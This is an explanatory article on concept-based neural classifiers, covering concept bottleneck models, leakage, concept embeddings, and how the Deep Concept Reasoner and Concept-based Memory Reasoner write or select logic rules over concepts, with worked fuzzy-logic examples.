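# Neural models that write and run a logic rule over concepts for each input

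## Why generate a rule for each input instead of using one fixed label predictor?

A concept-based classifier is a machine-learning model that predicts a label from concepts, which are properties people have names for. Given a photograph of a bird, it first estimates whether the wings are black, whether the beak is hooked and so on, and then predicts the species from those estimates. Most of these models use the same fixed function to turn concepts into a label for every input. In a smaller family, which began with the Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) in 2023, a neural network writes a short logic rule for each input, such as "yellow and not round" for a banana, and the model runs that rule on the concept estimates to get the label. Researchers developed this approach because models with a fixed function tend to be either readable or accurate, but not both.

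### The concept bottleneck

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the fixed-function design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept encoder g takes the raw input x, here the pixels of a photograph, and returns a vector ĉ = g(x) with one entry per concept. Each entry is usually a truth value, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly the encoder predicts that the concept is present. A label predictor f then maps ĉ to the label, ŷ = f(ĉ). The vector is called a bottleneck because f receives no other information about the photograph. In their bird model, the vector has 112 entries and the label is one of 200 species.

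The bottleneck lets a person correct the model by overwriting a concept's value, which is called a concept intervention. Koh and colleagues also built a version for knee x-rays. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only an image artefact, they can overwrite that value, and f recomputes the severity of the arthritis.

There are three ways to train such a model, and the choice considerably affects what information the truth values contain. Independent training fits g and f separately, each on the true concept annotations. Sequential training fits g first and then fits f on g's outputs. Joint training fits both at once and minimises a weighted sum of the concept error and the label error.

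The designer must also choose what kind of function f is. For the birds, Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer, which a person can read as a table of weights showing how much each attribute adds to or subtracts from each species' score. For the x-rays, they used a small three-layer neural network, which cannot be read this way.

### What a readable predictor cannot compute

A linear predictor cannot compute the exclusive or (XOR) of two concepts, c₁ and c₂, which is 1 when exactly one of them holds. The predictor computes the score w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + b and answers 1 when it is above zero. Answering 1 when only c₁ holds requires w₁ + b > 0, and answering 1 when only c₂ holds requires w₂ + b > 0. Adding the two gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. If neither holds, the answer must be 0, so b ≤ 0, and therefore w₁ + w₂ + b > 0. This is the score when both concepts hold, so the predictor answers 1 when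 it should answer 0. It fails because it gives each concept one weight regardless of the other's value, while in XOR the effect of c₁ reverses depending on c₂.

A decision tree handles XOR with two levels of questions and remains readable. However, *Interpretable Concept-Based Memory Reasoning* (Debot, Giannini and colleagues, 2024) points out that a tree is not differentiable, so gradient descent cannot train it together with the encoder. In the paper's test on adding two handwritten digits, a linear predictor got 0% of the pairs fully right and a tree got about 97%.

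Neither a rule for each input nor a fixed label predictor can make up for information the concepts lack. Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models*, call a concept set incomplete when it is not a sufficient statistic for the label, meaning that someone who knew every true concept value could still predict the label better by looking at the input. In their clothing example, the concept "tops" fits a T-shirt, a pullover and a shirt equally well. Incomplete sets arise because annotation costs money, nobody knows all the relevant concepts, or the designers want short explanations.

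In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) give an example simple enough to work out by hand. Three independent random numbers each have a concept, "is positive", and the label is 1 when at least two of the three are positive. Suppose the third concept is removed. When the remaining two agree, they determine the label. When they disagree, which happens half the time, the label depends on the sign of the third number, so any guess has a 50% chance of being right. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed 75%. Mahinpei and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random example with label 1 above a random example with label 0, with ties counting half. The highest possible AUC here is 0.875, and a neural network they trained on the true values of the two concepts reached exactly that.

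### Leakage

A jointly trained bottleneck model with the same two concepts scored 0.999, which would have been impossible if its two concept scores had expressed only the two signs. The encoder had also stored information about the third number in the decimals of these scores, and each score alone predicted that number's sign with an AUC of about 0.75. Leakage occurs when concept scores give the label predictor information about the label that the concepts themselves do not express.

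Joint training encourages leakage because it pushes the encoder to put any information into ĉ that lowers the label error. But Mahinpei and colleagues also found leakage under sequential training, where the encoder never sees the label. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every four and five, and trained an encoder for just two concepts, "is 4" and "is 5". Neither concept is ever true in these data, so a predictor that uses them to tell whether a digit is odd or even should be no more than 50% accurate, but it reached 69%. They suggest this is because the score for "is 4" depends on how far the image lies from the boundary between fours and everything else, and that distance carries information about where the image lies relative to the others.

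Kalampalikis and colleagues define leakage as the model's accuracy minus the accuracy of the best possible predictor given the true concepts, or zero if the difference is negative. The odd-or-even model's leakage is 19 percentage points.

This matters most when someone acts on the concepts. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which the biopsy concepts do not cover. A jointly trained model may learn to encode the spread in its tumour-grade score. A clinician who then corrects the grade also erases the information about spread, and the recommendation changes for a reason unrelated to grade. The paper lists incomplete concept sets among the causes of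 this leakage, along with a misspecified final head, meaning a label predictor of the wrong form for the task. So using a linear layer on an XOR-like problem may not only reduce accuracy but also, under joint training, lead the encoder to distort the concepts.

An obvious remedy is to use hard concepts, which means rounding each truth value to 0 or 1 before passing it to f. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports a test on synthetic data whose concepts are uninformative about the label by design. Accuracy was high with unrounded scores but fell to about 0.5 with rounded ones, as it should with uninformative concepts. It is less clear whether rounding removes all leakage. Parisini and colleagues hold that a model with hard concepts has no leakage by definition, but they mean a model with independent training, whose predictor learned from true annotations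 and so could not learn to exploit patterns in the encoder's output. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless random yes/no concepts can capture a surprising amount of information about the data, and they doubt that rounding fully solves the problem. To the extent that rounding works, it also brings back the limit on accuracy, so the model with two of the three signs returns to 75%.

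### Concept embeddings

Another way to recover accuracy is to give each concept more room. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, attach vectors to the concepts. For each concept the network computes from the input one vector c⁺ for the case that the concept holds and another, c⁻, for the case that it does not. A small scoring function turns the pair into a probability p, and the concept's embedding is the mixture

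p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻.

The label predictor receives all the concept embeddings side by side. If the encoder gives "white wings" a probability of 0.1 and an expert knows that the wings are white, the expert sets p to 1, which changes the concept's embedding from 0.1·c⁺ + 0.9·c⁻ to c⁺. To make the model respond to such corrections, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues apply them at random during training, with a probability of 0.25 per concept in their experiments.

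These models matched or beat ordinary neural networks in accuracy, and they beat models with scalar concepts by wide margins where the label was not a linear function of the concepts or the concept set was incomplete. But a person can't interpret the individual numbers in their concept embeddings. *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an embedding for "yellow" that begins 2.3, 0.3, −3.5. A linear layer or decision tree over such embeddings is therefore no more readable than a neural network, however simple its form.

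Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues dispute that there is a trade-off. Their embeddings separate cleanly into "concept holds" and "concept does not hold", and also worked well for predicting concepts that the model had never been taught. But among birds with white wings, the embeddings cluster by species. Accuracy also held up when they deliberately set a few concepts to the wrong value, which they attribute to task information that survives in the "incorrect" vectors. They count both findings as strengths, but both are problems for someone who wants to know whether the label depends on white wings. Parisini and colleagues conclude that embedding models still face the trade-off and favor accuracy.

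### One prediction or all of them

A model is locally interpretable if a person can understand how the concepts led to the label for one given input. Debot and colleagues acknowledge that this is still possible to a degree with a neural label predictor, by repeatedly changing a concept and watching the label. A model is globally interpretable if a person can understand its behaviour on every possible input. A small decision tree over the concepts' truth values is globally interpretable because the whole tree fits on a page. Someone needs global interpretability to check a model before deployment, for instance to prove that it never predicts "apple" when "blue" holds.

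### A formula for each input

DCR and its successor, the Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR, 2024), split the label predictor into two parts. A neural network uses embeddings or the input itself to produce a small formula over the concepts. The formula then computes the label from the concepts' truth values alone. DCR generates a new formula for each input, while CMR selects one from a limited learned set.

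When the label is the XOR of two concepts, c₁ and c₂, the network can produce "c₁ and not c₂" for an input where only c₁ holds and "c₂ and not c₁" for one where only c₂ holds. Each rule is a plain conjunction that anyone can check, and no single rule has to cover all the cases.

The split also helps when the concept set is incomplete. In the three-number example with the third concept deleted, suppose the first number is positive and the second is negative. A network that can see the third number may produce "first positive and second not positive" when the label should be 1, and "first positive and second positive" when it should be 0. With accurate concept values, the first formula is true and the second is false, so the 75% ceiling no longer applies. But the reader learns nothing from the formula about the third number, which determined the label. That information now enters through the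 choice of formula, and an uninterpretable network makes that choice.

Kalampalikis and colleagues prefer to supply the missing information more openly, through a separate side-channel to the label predictor, with a penalty that keeps the channel from replacing the concepts. They exempt models with such a channel from their definition of leakage because these models can legitimately do better than the concepts alone allow.

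### The logic in the rules

In these rules, a literal is a concept or its negation, and a conjunction (∧, "and") is true when all its parts are true. An implication, a ⇒ b, is false only when a is true and b is false, so it means "not a, or b". Inside a conjunction, this lets a switch b on or off. When a is false, the implication is true whatever b is, so it has no effect on the conjunction.

Truth values lie between 0 and 1, so the models use fuzzy logic, which replaces logical operations with arithmetic. Two versions are common, shown here with a = 0.7 and b = 0.4.

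| Operation | Minimum version | Product version |
|---|---|---|
| not a | 1 − a = 0.3 | 1 − a = 0.3 |
| a and b | min(a, b) = 0.4 | a × b = 0.28 |
| a or b | max(a, b) = 0.7 | a + b − ab = 0.82 |
| a ⇒ b (not a, or b) | max(1 − a, b) = 0.4 | 0.3 + 0.4 − 0.12 = 0.58 |

The minimum and product versions both agree with ordinary logic when all truth values are 0 or 1. Between those values they can differ a lot. A conjunction of ten literals, each at 0.9, has the value 0.9 in the minimum version and about 0.35 in the product version. Barbiero and colleagues used the minimum version for DCR, while Debot and colleagues used the product when they trained DCR for comparison.

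### The recurring datasets

Most of the experiments on these models draw on nine datasets.

- XOR consists of pairs of numbers between 0 and 1, with two concepts for whether each number exceeds 0.5 and the exclusive or of the two as the label.
- Trigonometry derives seven features from three hidden random numbers; the concepts are the signs of the three, and the label is whether two of them have a positive sum, which the signs alone cannot always settle.
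- Dot asks whether two random vectors point in the same direction, with concepts that only compare them with reference vectors.
- MNIST-Addition (MNIST+ in Debot and colleagues) pairs images of handwritten digits and asks for their sum, with the identity of each digit as the concepts; a variant, MNIST+\*, leaves out the concepts for 0 and 1.
- C-MNIST colours each digit red or green at random and asks whether it is even or odd, so that the colour concepts are irrelevant.
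- CelebA holds more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities with 40 annotated attributes, some of which serve as concepts and others as labels, in a split that differs from paper to paper.
- CUB is the bird collection, with 11,788 photographs; Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote, and Debot and colleagues use only the first ten species.
- CEBaB contains written reviews, to classify as positive or negative, with concepts that rate food, ambience, service and noise as good, bad or unknown.
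- Mutagenicity contains 4,337 molecules in the form of graphs, to classify as mutagenic or not, and has no concept annotations, so Barbiero and colleagues extracted 30 concepts by clustering the internal representations of a trained network.

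## How does the Deep Concept Reasoner write and run a rule?

The Deep Concept Reasoner (DCR) replaces only the label predictor of a concept-based model. The concept encoder must return both an embedding and a truth value for each concept. DCR's neural networks use the embeddings to write one rule for each class. Running a rule on the truth values gives the score of its class. A fruit classifier with the classes "banana" and "apple" writes two rules for every photograph, and a model that adds two handwritten digits writes 19, one for each possible sum.

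Each rule is a conjunction of literals. Barbiero and colleagues illustrate this with three concepts, "soft", "round" and "yellow", and the rule

banana ⇔ yellow ∧ ¬round.

The double arrow means "if and only if". The rule omits "soft" because bananas can be soft or hard. To write such a rule, DCR has to determine each concept's role (whether it appears as is or negated) and its relevance (whether it appears at all).

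### Writing the rule

Let e be the embedding of a concept and c its truth value. For each class, DCR has a role network, φ, which takes e and returns a number from 0 to 1. A 1 means the concept appears in the rule unnegated, and a 0 means it appears negated. For the class "banana", φ should return 1 for yellow and 0 for round.

A separate relevance network, ψ, takes the same embedding and returns the relevance r, also from 0 to 1. A 1 keeps the concept in the rule and a 0 removes it. For "banana", r should be 0 for soft and 1 for the other two. (One sentence in the paper swaps the values for soft and yellow, but its worked examples have them this way round.)

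Both are small two-layer networks that process one embedding at a time. The role network for "banana" applies the same weights to round and to yellow, so its outputs for the two differ only if their embeddings differ. This makes DCR independent of the number of concepts. Barbiero and colleagues used this on CelebA by training DCR on the three most frequent attributes and testing it, without retraining, on the third, fourth and fifth most frequent.

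### Running the rule

From here on the embeddings play no part. DCR first computes the truth value ℓ of each literal by checking whether the role and the concept's truth value agree:

ℓ = (φ ⇔ c) = (φ ⇒ c) ∧ (c ⇒ φ).

If φ is 1, ℓ equals c. If φ is 0, ℓ equals 1 − c, the truth value of "not c".

An implication then filters out the irrelevant literals:

r ⇒ ℓ.

If r is 1, this equals ℓ. If r is 0, it equals 1, which drops the literal from the conjunction. The score ŷ of the class is the conjunction of all k filtered literals:

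ŷ = (r₁ ⇒ ℓ₁) ∧ (r₂ ⇒ ℓ₂) ∧ … ∧ (rₖ ⇒ ℓₖ).

In the paper's example, the fruit is soft, not round, and yellow, so the truth values are 1, 0 and 1. The roles are 0, 0 and 1, and the relevances are 0, 1 and 1. For soft, the role and the truth value differ, so the literal is 0, but the relevance of 0 changes it to 1. For round, the role and the truth value are both 0, so the literal "not round" is 1, and the relevance of 1 leaves it unchanged. Yellow also gives 1. All three filtered literals are 1, so the score for "banana" is 1. If the same rule ran on a round fruit, the literal "not round" would be 0 and so would the score.

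### What the embeddings have to contain

Because φ processes only one embedding at a time, DCR works on some problems, such as XOR, only if an embedding contains more than its own concept's truth value. Suppose c₁ and c₂ are both relevant and each embedding contains only its concept's truth value. Then each concept's role can depend only on that concept's truth value. The score is therefore a conjunction of one condition on c₁ and another on c₂, which cannot express XOR.

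The class "exactly one of c₁ and c₂ holds" must be true when only c₁ holds and when only c₂ holds. The condition on each concept must therefore be true whether or not that concept holds. But then the class is also true when both concepts hold, which is wrong.

So DCR can solve XOR only if the embedding of at least one concept contains information about the other concept or the label. The embedding can contain this information because the encoder computes every embedding from the whole input. A literal in a rule can therefore look like a statement about a single concept even though its role depends on much more than that concept.

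### The same example with soft values

In practice, the networks and the encoder return values between 0 and 1. For example, a fruit might have truth values of 0.7 for soft, 0.1 for round and 0.9 for yellow. DCR uses the minimum version of fuzzy logic to calculate the result as follows.

| Minimum version | Soft | Round | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth value c | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Role φ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
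| Relevance r | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| φ ⇒ c = max(1 − φ, c) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| c ⇒ φ = max(1 − c, φ) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Literal ℓ, the smaller of the two | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Filtered literal, max(1 − r, ℓ) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The score is the smallest filtered literal, min(0.9, 0.9, 0.8) = 0.8.

To compute the score, the Deep Concept Reasoner takes each truth value c, or 1 − c if the role is below 0.5, and limits it to the range between φ and 1 − φ. If the result is below 1 − r, the model raises it to 1 − r. The score is the smallest of the resulting values.

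The truth value for yellow is 0.9, but its role value of 0.8 caps the literal at 0.8. The final score is therefore just the output of the role network for yellow, and it would still be 0.8 if the encoder raised the truth value to 1. The minimum also affects learning, because the training signal from this input reaches the banana networks only through that one role value. Gradient descent through minimums and maximums is prone to getting stuck for this sort of reason.

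In the product version, a ⇒ b simplifies to 1 − a(1 − b).

| Product version | Soft | Round | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| φ ⇒ c = 1 − φ(1 − c) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| c ⇒ φ = 1 − c(1 − φ) | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Literal ℓ, the product of the two | 0.464 | 0.828 | 0.754 |
| Filtered literal, 1 − r(1 − ℓ) | 0.946 | 0.845 | 0.767 |

The score is 0.946 × 0.845 × 0.767, or about 0.61. Here every value affects the score, so every value gets a training signal. But small reductions add up. Soft has a relevance of only 0.1 but still lowers the score by about 5%, and ten concepts like it would lower it by about 42%.

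### How the temperature changes the length of a rule

Short rules are easier to read, so Barbiero and colleagues make the concepts compete for relevance. The relevance network first gives each concept a raw score s, which can be any number. A log-softmax then compares it with the scores of all k concepts:

γᵢ = sᵢ − log(exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₖ)).

This γ is the logarithm of the concept's share of the total, so it is always negative when there is more than one concept. The relevance is

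rᵢ = σ(γᵢ − τ · γ̄),

where γ̄ is the average of all the γ values, σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and τ is the temperature, which the user sets. Since γ̄ is negative, a higher τ raises every relevance and makes the rules longer, and a lower τ makes them shorter. PyTorch Concepts' *Source code for torch_concepts.nn.functional*, from a software library for concept-based models, contains the same function.

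At τ = 1 the logarithm cancels out, and the relevance is σ(sᵢ − s̄), where s̄ is the average raw score. A concept then has a relevance above 0.5 only if its score is above average. Suppose the raw scores are −2 for soft and 1 each for round and yellow.

| Temperature τ | Soft | Round | Yellow | Concepts with relevance above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.33 | none |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.73 | round, yellow |
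| 2 | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.94 | round, yellow |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.99 | all three |

Both extremes cause problems. A concept with relevance r can't lower the score below 1 − r, so at τ = 0 the score for "banana" is at least 0.67 in the minimum version, whatever the fruit looks like. After rounding, the rule has no literals left and is always true. τ = 1 is too strict for XOR because two concepts cannot both be above their own average, so the network can never fully keep both literals of "c₁ and not c₂". This may be why Barbiero and colleagues chose a much higher value. They tested temperatures from 0.1 to 10 on the birds, but report using τ = 100 for all five datasets on which they measured rule length.

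At τ = 100 the formula hardly filters out any concepts. With 2 to 30 concepts, every relevance is practically 1, regardless of the raw scores. The formula subtracts 100 times the average of the γ values, which are negative, so the subtraction raises every concept's score. Each concept's own γ makes up 1/k of that average. With 30 concepts, the subtraction therefore adds more than three times the amount that a concept's own γ takes away, and the other concepts' γ values add more.

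The measured lengths only partly fit this. They are averages over the rules for single inputs. The last column is for a decision tree that Barbiero and colleagues trained on the truth values.

| Dataset | Concepts available | Literals per DCR rule | Literals per decision-tree rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Trigonometry | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Dot | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mutagenicity | 30 | 13.57 | 4.84 |
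| CelebA | 3 | 1 | 1 |

On the first three datasets, the rules contain every available concept. For Trigonometry this is one too many, because the rules include the sign of the third hidden number, which plays no part in the label. The published formula would keep all 30 concepts on Mutagenicity and all three on CelebA, so the lengths of 13.57 and 1 are harder to explain. Barbiero and colleagues do not comment on the difference. Their code may compute relevance or count literals differently.

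DCR can produce rules much shorter than the list of concepts. On MNIST-Addition, the rules that Barbiero and colleagues print have two literals each, although there are 20 concepts. Their paper does not state the temperature for that experiment, so it is unclear how much the competition for relevance shortens the rules.

### Training

Every step from embedding to score is differentiable, except at isolated points where a minimum or maximum switches from one input to another. Gradient descent can therefore train DCR on its own or together with the encoder.

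For most of their experiments, Barbiero and colleagues trained the Deep Concept Reasoner separately from the model that supplies its concepts. They first trained a complete Concept Embedding Model, the design that mixes two vectors per concept, and saved its embeddings and truth values. Each embedding had 128 numbers on XOR, Trigonometry and Dot, and 16 on CelebA. They then trained the role and relevance networks on this saved data for 3,000 passes.

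Mutagenicity needed a different first step because it has no concept annotations. A trained graph neural network computes a vector for each atom, and clusters of these vectors serve as the concepts. A concept holds for a molecule that contains an atom from its cluster, and its embedding is then the atom vector closest to the cluster's centre. DCR then trained for 7,000 passes.

Even when the embeddings are trained separately, they may already contain information about the label before DCR starts. A Concept Embedding Model has its own label predictor and learns to minimise the label error along with the concept error. The graph network also learned from the labels. As the XOR argument shows, DCR sometimes needs such extra information.

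PyTorch, Explain!'s *Deep Concept Reasoning tutorial*, which accompanies the official code, trains the encoder and DCR together on XOR. The loss is the concept error plus half the label error. Through the encoder, the label error can change the truth values, which affect whether a literal holds, and the embeddings, which affect what the rule is. Only the concept error trains the truth values to match the annotations. No part of the loss compares the rule with a correct one or penalises long rules, so only the competition for relevance favours short rules.

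MNIST-Addition was harder because Barbiero and colleagues withheld the concept labels there. The model saw pairs of images and their sums but never the identity of a digit. The 20 concepts are the ten possible digits for each of the two images. Without a concept error, the encoder has no reason to commit to one digit, and it can use the whole pattern of ten probabilities as a code for whatever helps to predict the sum. Barbiero and colleagues made two changes to prevent this:

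- They added a Gumbel-softmax layer, which randomly picks one digit according to the predicted probabilities and still lets gradients through, so that the model has to make a clear choice.
- They added a second label predictor, a small neural network that sees only the concept probabilities and not the embeddings, with its own loss. This pushes the encoder to put the identity of the digit into the probabilities.

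With these additions, the rules matched ordinary addition almost perfectly once someone had worked out which learned concept stood for which digit.

### From single rules to a formula for the whole class

A rule for one photograph does not describe how the model recognises bananas in general. To get an overview, Barbiero and colleagues collect the rules that DCR writes for the training inputs, make them Boolean and join the rules of each class with "or". For the sum 17 this gives

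sum is 17 ⇔ (first is 9 ∧ second is 8) ∨ (first is 8 ∧ second is 9).

The simplest way to make a rule Boolean is to round its roles and relevances at 0.5. In the example with soft values, this removes the concept "soft", negates "round" and keeps "yellow", which gives back the rule "yellow and not round".

With the minimum version, a rule is true on the rounded truth values exactly when its soft score is above 0.5, leaving aside values of exactly 0.5. This is because a minimum is above 0.5 exactly when all its parts are, a maximum is above 0.5 exactly when at least one part is, and 1 − a is above 0.5 exactly when a is below it. A product, however, can fall below 0.5 even when all its factors are above it. *Logic of Hypotheses* (2025) uses the minimum version in its own rule learner because rounding preserves the decisions, and notes that a leading rule learner based on the product version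 cannot guarantee that its extracted rules are as accurate as the model.

Rounding loses the order of the classes. If "banana" scores 0.8 and "lemon" scores 0.6, the model picks banana, but both rounded rules are true. This rarely mattered for the rules that Barbiero and colleagues list from three simple datasets (XOR, Trigonometry and MNIST-Addition), where the rounded and soft versions gave different labels in at most 0.02% of cases.

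The formula for a class should leave out rules written for inputs of other classes. For example, DCR writes a rule for "17" even when the digits are two fives. That rule only has to be false for two fives, so it could be true for other pairs that do not add up to 17. The paper's equation joins a class's rules over all training inputs without excluding these, but the published counts for MNIST-Addition suggest that the actual procedure does exclude them. The counts add up to just under 10,000 for 10,000 training examples, or about one rule per example, presumably the one for the predicted class.

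The counts help readers spot mistakes. The rule "first is 3 and second is 6" appears 89 times for the sum 9 and once for the sum 8. Joining the rules with "or" drops these counts, so the formulas for 8 and 9 are both true for a three and a six. A reader who sees that the rule appears only once for 8 can discard it there.

### Why the formula covers only the inputs it came from

PyTorch, Explain!'s *pytorch explain*, the main page of the official code, shows that an older family of models, Logic Explained Networks, also explains a class with an "or" of conjunctions. For DCR, this formula only summarizes rules the model has already written. DCR never uses it to predict, and its networks can write a new rule for the next input. If no training pair had a nine followed by an eight, the formula for 17 would lack that case, but DCR might still write the right rule for that pair.

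The formula can even disagree with the model on the training inputs, because it contains only truth values. Take again the three random numbers with the third concept missing. When the first two signs differ, DCR can write a true or a false rule for label 1, depending on the third number. The formula collects the true rules:

(first ∧ second) ∨ (first ∧ ¬second) ∨ (¬first ∧ second).

This simplifies to "first or second", which is back at the 75% ceiling even if DCR itself makes no mistakes. Combining the rules into one formula therefore loses everything DCR gained from the embeddings.

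Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is an approximation and that DCR's global behaviour is not directly interpretable. They also expect global formulas to be longer than the rules for single inputs, especially when many combinations of concepts lead to the same label.

### Finding counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have led to a different label. To find one, Barbiero and colleagues rank the concepts in the rule by DCR's relevances, flip the truth value of the most relevant concept, and continue down the list until the prediction changes.

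In the example with soft values, the concept "yellow" has the highest relevance, 0.95. Flipping it from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces its literal to 0.2 and lowers the score for "banana" from 0.8 to 0.2. The explanation is that the fruit would not have been a banana if it had not been yellow. Flipping the concept "soft" instead would have left the score at 0.8.

A conjunction fails if one fully relevant literal fails, so one flip is often enough to rule out the original class. Changing the prediction to another class can take more flips, because that class's score must become the highest. In one published XOR example, a single flip changes the label from 1 to 0. A Trigonometry example needs two flips, and a CelebA example needs all three.

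At τ = 100, the published formula makes the relevances practically equal, so ranking by them would leave the order of the flips close to arbitrary. Barbiero and colleagues also don't specify whether the rule stays fixed during the search, though they call the result a "new rule", which suggests that they let it change. In the tutorial code, DCR receives the embeddings and the truth values as separate inputs, so a user can flip a truth value without changing the rule. But in a Concept Embedding Model, the embedding is a mixture that depends on the truth value, so a flip made there also changes the embedding, and DCR may write a different rule. If the rule does change, a reader can't use the original one to predict what a flip will do.

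## How does the Concept-based Memory Reasoner select a rule from a stored set?

The Concept-based Memory Reasoner (CMR) learns a fixed set of rules, called a rulebook, for each label during training. For each input, a neural network called the selector gives every stored rule a probability, and the model runs the rules on the predicted concept values. CMR never writes a new rule for an input, so a person can read all its rules before anyone uses it. On CelebA, Debot and colleagues allowed at most five rules for each of three labels, or 15 in total.

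### The factorisation

CMR is a probability model with four variables: the input x, the concept values c, the rule r and the label y, which is 1 or 0. It splits their joint probability into three factors:

p(y, r, c | x) = p(y | c, r) · p(r | x) · p(c | x).

The last factor is the concept encoder, which gives each concept an independent probability. The middle factor is the choice of rule. The first factor runs the rule on the concept values. It has no learned parameters, because it gives probability 1 to the rule's answer and 0 to the other.

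The factorisation assumes that, given the input, the choice of rule and the concept values are independent of each other. It also assumes that the input affects the label only through the concept values and the choice of rule.

### How CMR stores a rule

CMR gives each concept one of three roles: positive (P), negative (N) or irrelevant (I), whereas DCR represents role and relevance separately. With the concepts "red", "square" and "on a table", the roles P, N and I give the rule "red and not square". A model with k concepts has 3ᵏ possible rules.

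CMR stores each rule as a rule embedding, a vector that it learns during training and that is the same for every input. A small neural network, the decoder, turns this vector into three probabilities for each concept, one per role. Debot and colleagues illustrate this with a rule for the label "apple":

| Role | Red | Square | On a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Negative | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
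| Irrelevant | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Taking the most likely role in each column gives the rule "red and not square". But during training, the embedding represents a probability distribution over all 27 possible rules. The decoder treats the roles as independent, so the probability of a rule is the product of its role probabilities. For "red and not square" this is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.50.

All the roles in a rule come from the same embedding. For XOR, CMR can therefore store "c₁ and not c₂" as one rule and "c₂ and not c₁" as another, without the extra information that DCR needs in its concept embeddings.

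### The selector

The selector computes one score per stored rule and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If p(j | x) is the probability of the j-th stored rule, the middle factor becomes

p(r | x) = Σⱼ p(j | x) · p(r | j),

where p(r | j) comes from the decoder. Only p(j | x) depends on the input.

In most experiments, the selector and the concept encoder both receive a vector that earlier layers of the network compute from the photograph or text. The selector can therefore use information that the concepts do not cover, as DCR can through its concept embeddings. On MNIST-Addition, where the concepts are enough to determine the label, Debot and colleagues gave the selector only the concept predictions. They used the image vector again for the variant without the concepts for 0 and 1.

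### Running a rule

To run a rule, CMR checks one condition per concept and joins the conditions with "and":

y = ⋀ᵢ [ (rᵢ = I) ∨ ( (rᵢ = P ⇒ cᵢ) ∧ (rᵢ = N ⇒ ¬cᵢ) ) ].

If a concept's role is irrelevant, its condition is always true. If the role is positive, the concept must be true, and if the role is negative, it must be false. An object that is red, not square and not on a table meets all three conditions of the rule "red and not square", so the label "apple" is 1. The same object fails the third condition of "red and on a table", so that rule gives 0.

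### Why training does not have to try every rule

CMR is trained to maximize the probability of the annotated concepts and labels in the training data. The data doesn't specify which rule produces each label, so CMR adds up the probabilities of all the rules that would produce it. Each of the m embeddings represents a distribution over 3ᵏ rules, where k is the number of concepts. CelebA has 37 concepts, which gives about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ rules.

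Fortunately, both parts of the sum split up by concept. The probability of a rule is a product of role probabilities. A rule is true exactly when no role contradicts its concept, so its truth value is also a product. Let f(rᵢ, cᵢ) be 0 if the role contradicts the concept value and 1 otherwise. Then the probability that the j-th stored rule is true is

p(y = 1 | c, j) = Σᵣ Πᵢ p(rᵢ | j) · f(rᵢ, cᵢ),

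where the sum runs over all 3ᵏ rules. Each factor contains the role of only one concept, so the sum can move inside the product:

p(y = 1 | c, j) = Πᵢ Σ p(rᵢ | j) · f(rᵢ, cᵢ),

where the inner sum now runs over only the three roles of concept i. If the concept holds, this inner sum is the probability of positive plus that of irrelevant. If it does not hold, it is the probability of negative plus that of irrelevant.

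For the red object that is neither square nor on a table, the table of roles gives 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8 for "red", 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 for "square" and 0.0 + 0.9 = 0.9 for "on a table". The stored rule is true with probability 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.648. Summing over the 27 rules one by one gives the same result. Label 0 has the remaining probability, 0.352.

For one training example with annotated concepts ĉ and label ŷ, the quantity to maximise is

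log p(ĉ | x) + log Σⱼ p(j | x) · p(ŷ | ĉ, j).

The first part has one term per concept. The second has m rules with k factors each, so the computation grows with k × m. With 37 concepts and five rules, the second part has 185 factors per label.

This calculation uses the annotated concept values. On CelebA, CUB and CEBaB, Debot and colleagues instead ran the rules on the encoder's predictions during training, rounded to 0 or 1, so that the model would learn to handle the encoder's mistakes. This takes the same amount of computation, because each concept still has only one value.

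### Making the rules describe typical examples

Maximising this quantity rewards correct labels but not informative rules. Suppose every banana for which the selector picks a certain rule is yellow. The rule is true for these bananas whether "yellow" is positive or irrelevant, so training does not favour "positive". In the extreme case, every concept is irrelevant and the rule is always true.

Debot and colleagues therefore add a term that rewards a rule for resembling the examples it applies to. They take the idea from prototype theory in cognitive science, in which people understand a category through typical members. For a positive example, meaning one with label 1, the term multiplies the contribution of each stored rule by

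q(ĉ | j) = Πᵢ ( 0.5 · p(rᵢ = I | j) + p(the role that matches ĉᵢ | j) ).

The matching role is positive if the concept holds and negative if it doesn't. Once the roles are certain, each concept contributes a factor of 1 if its role matches, 0.5 if it is irrelevant and 0 if its role contradicts the concept's value. For a banana that is soft, yellow and not round, the rule "yellow and not round" scores 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, while the always-true rule scores 0.5³ = 0.125. Both rules give the right label, but the first now counts four times as much. Because the term is inside the sum over rules, it also trains the selector to choose the stored rule that best describes the example.

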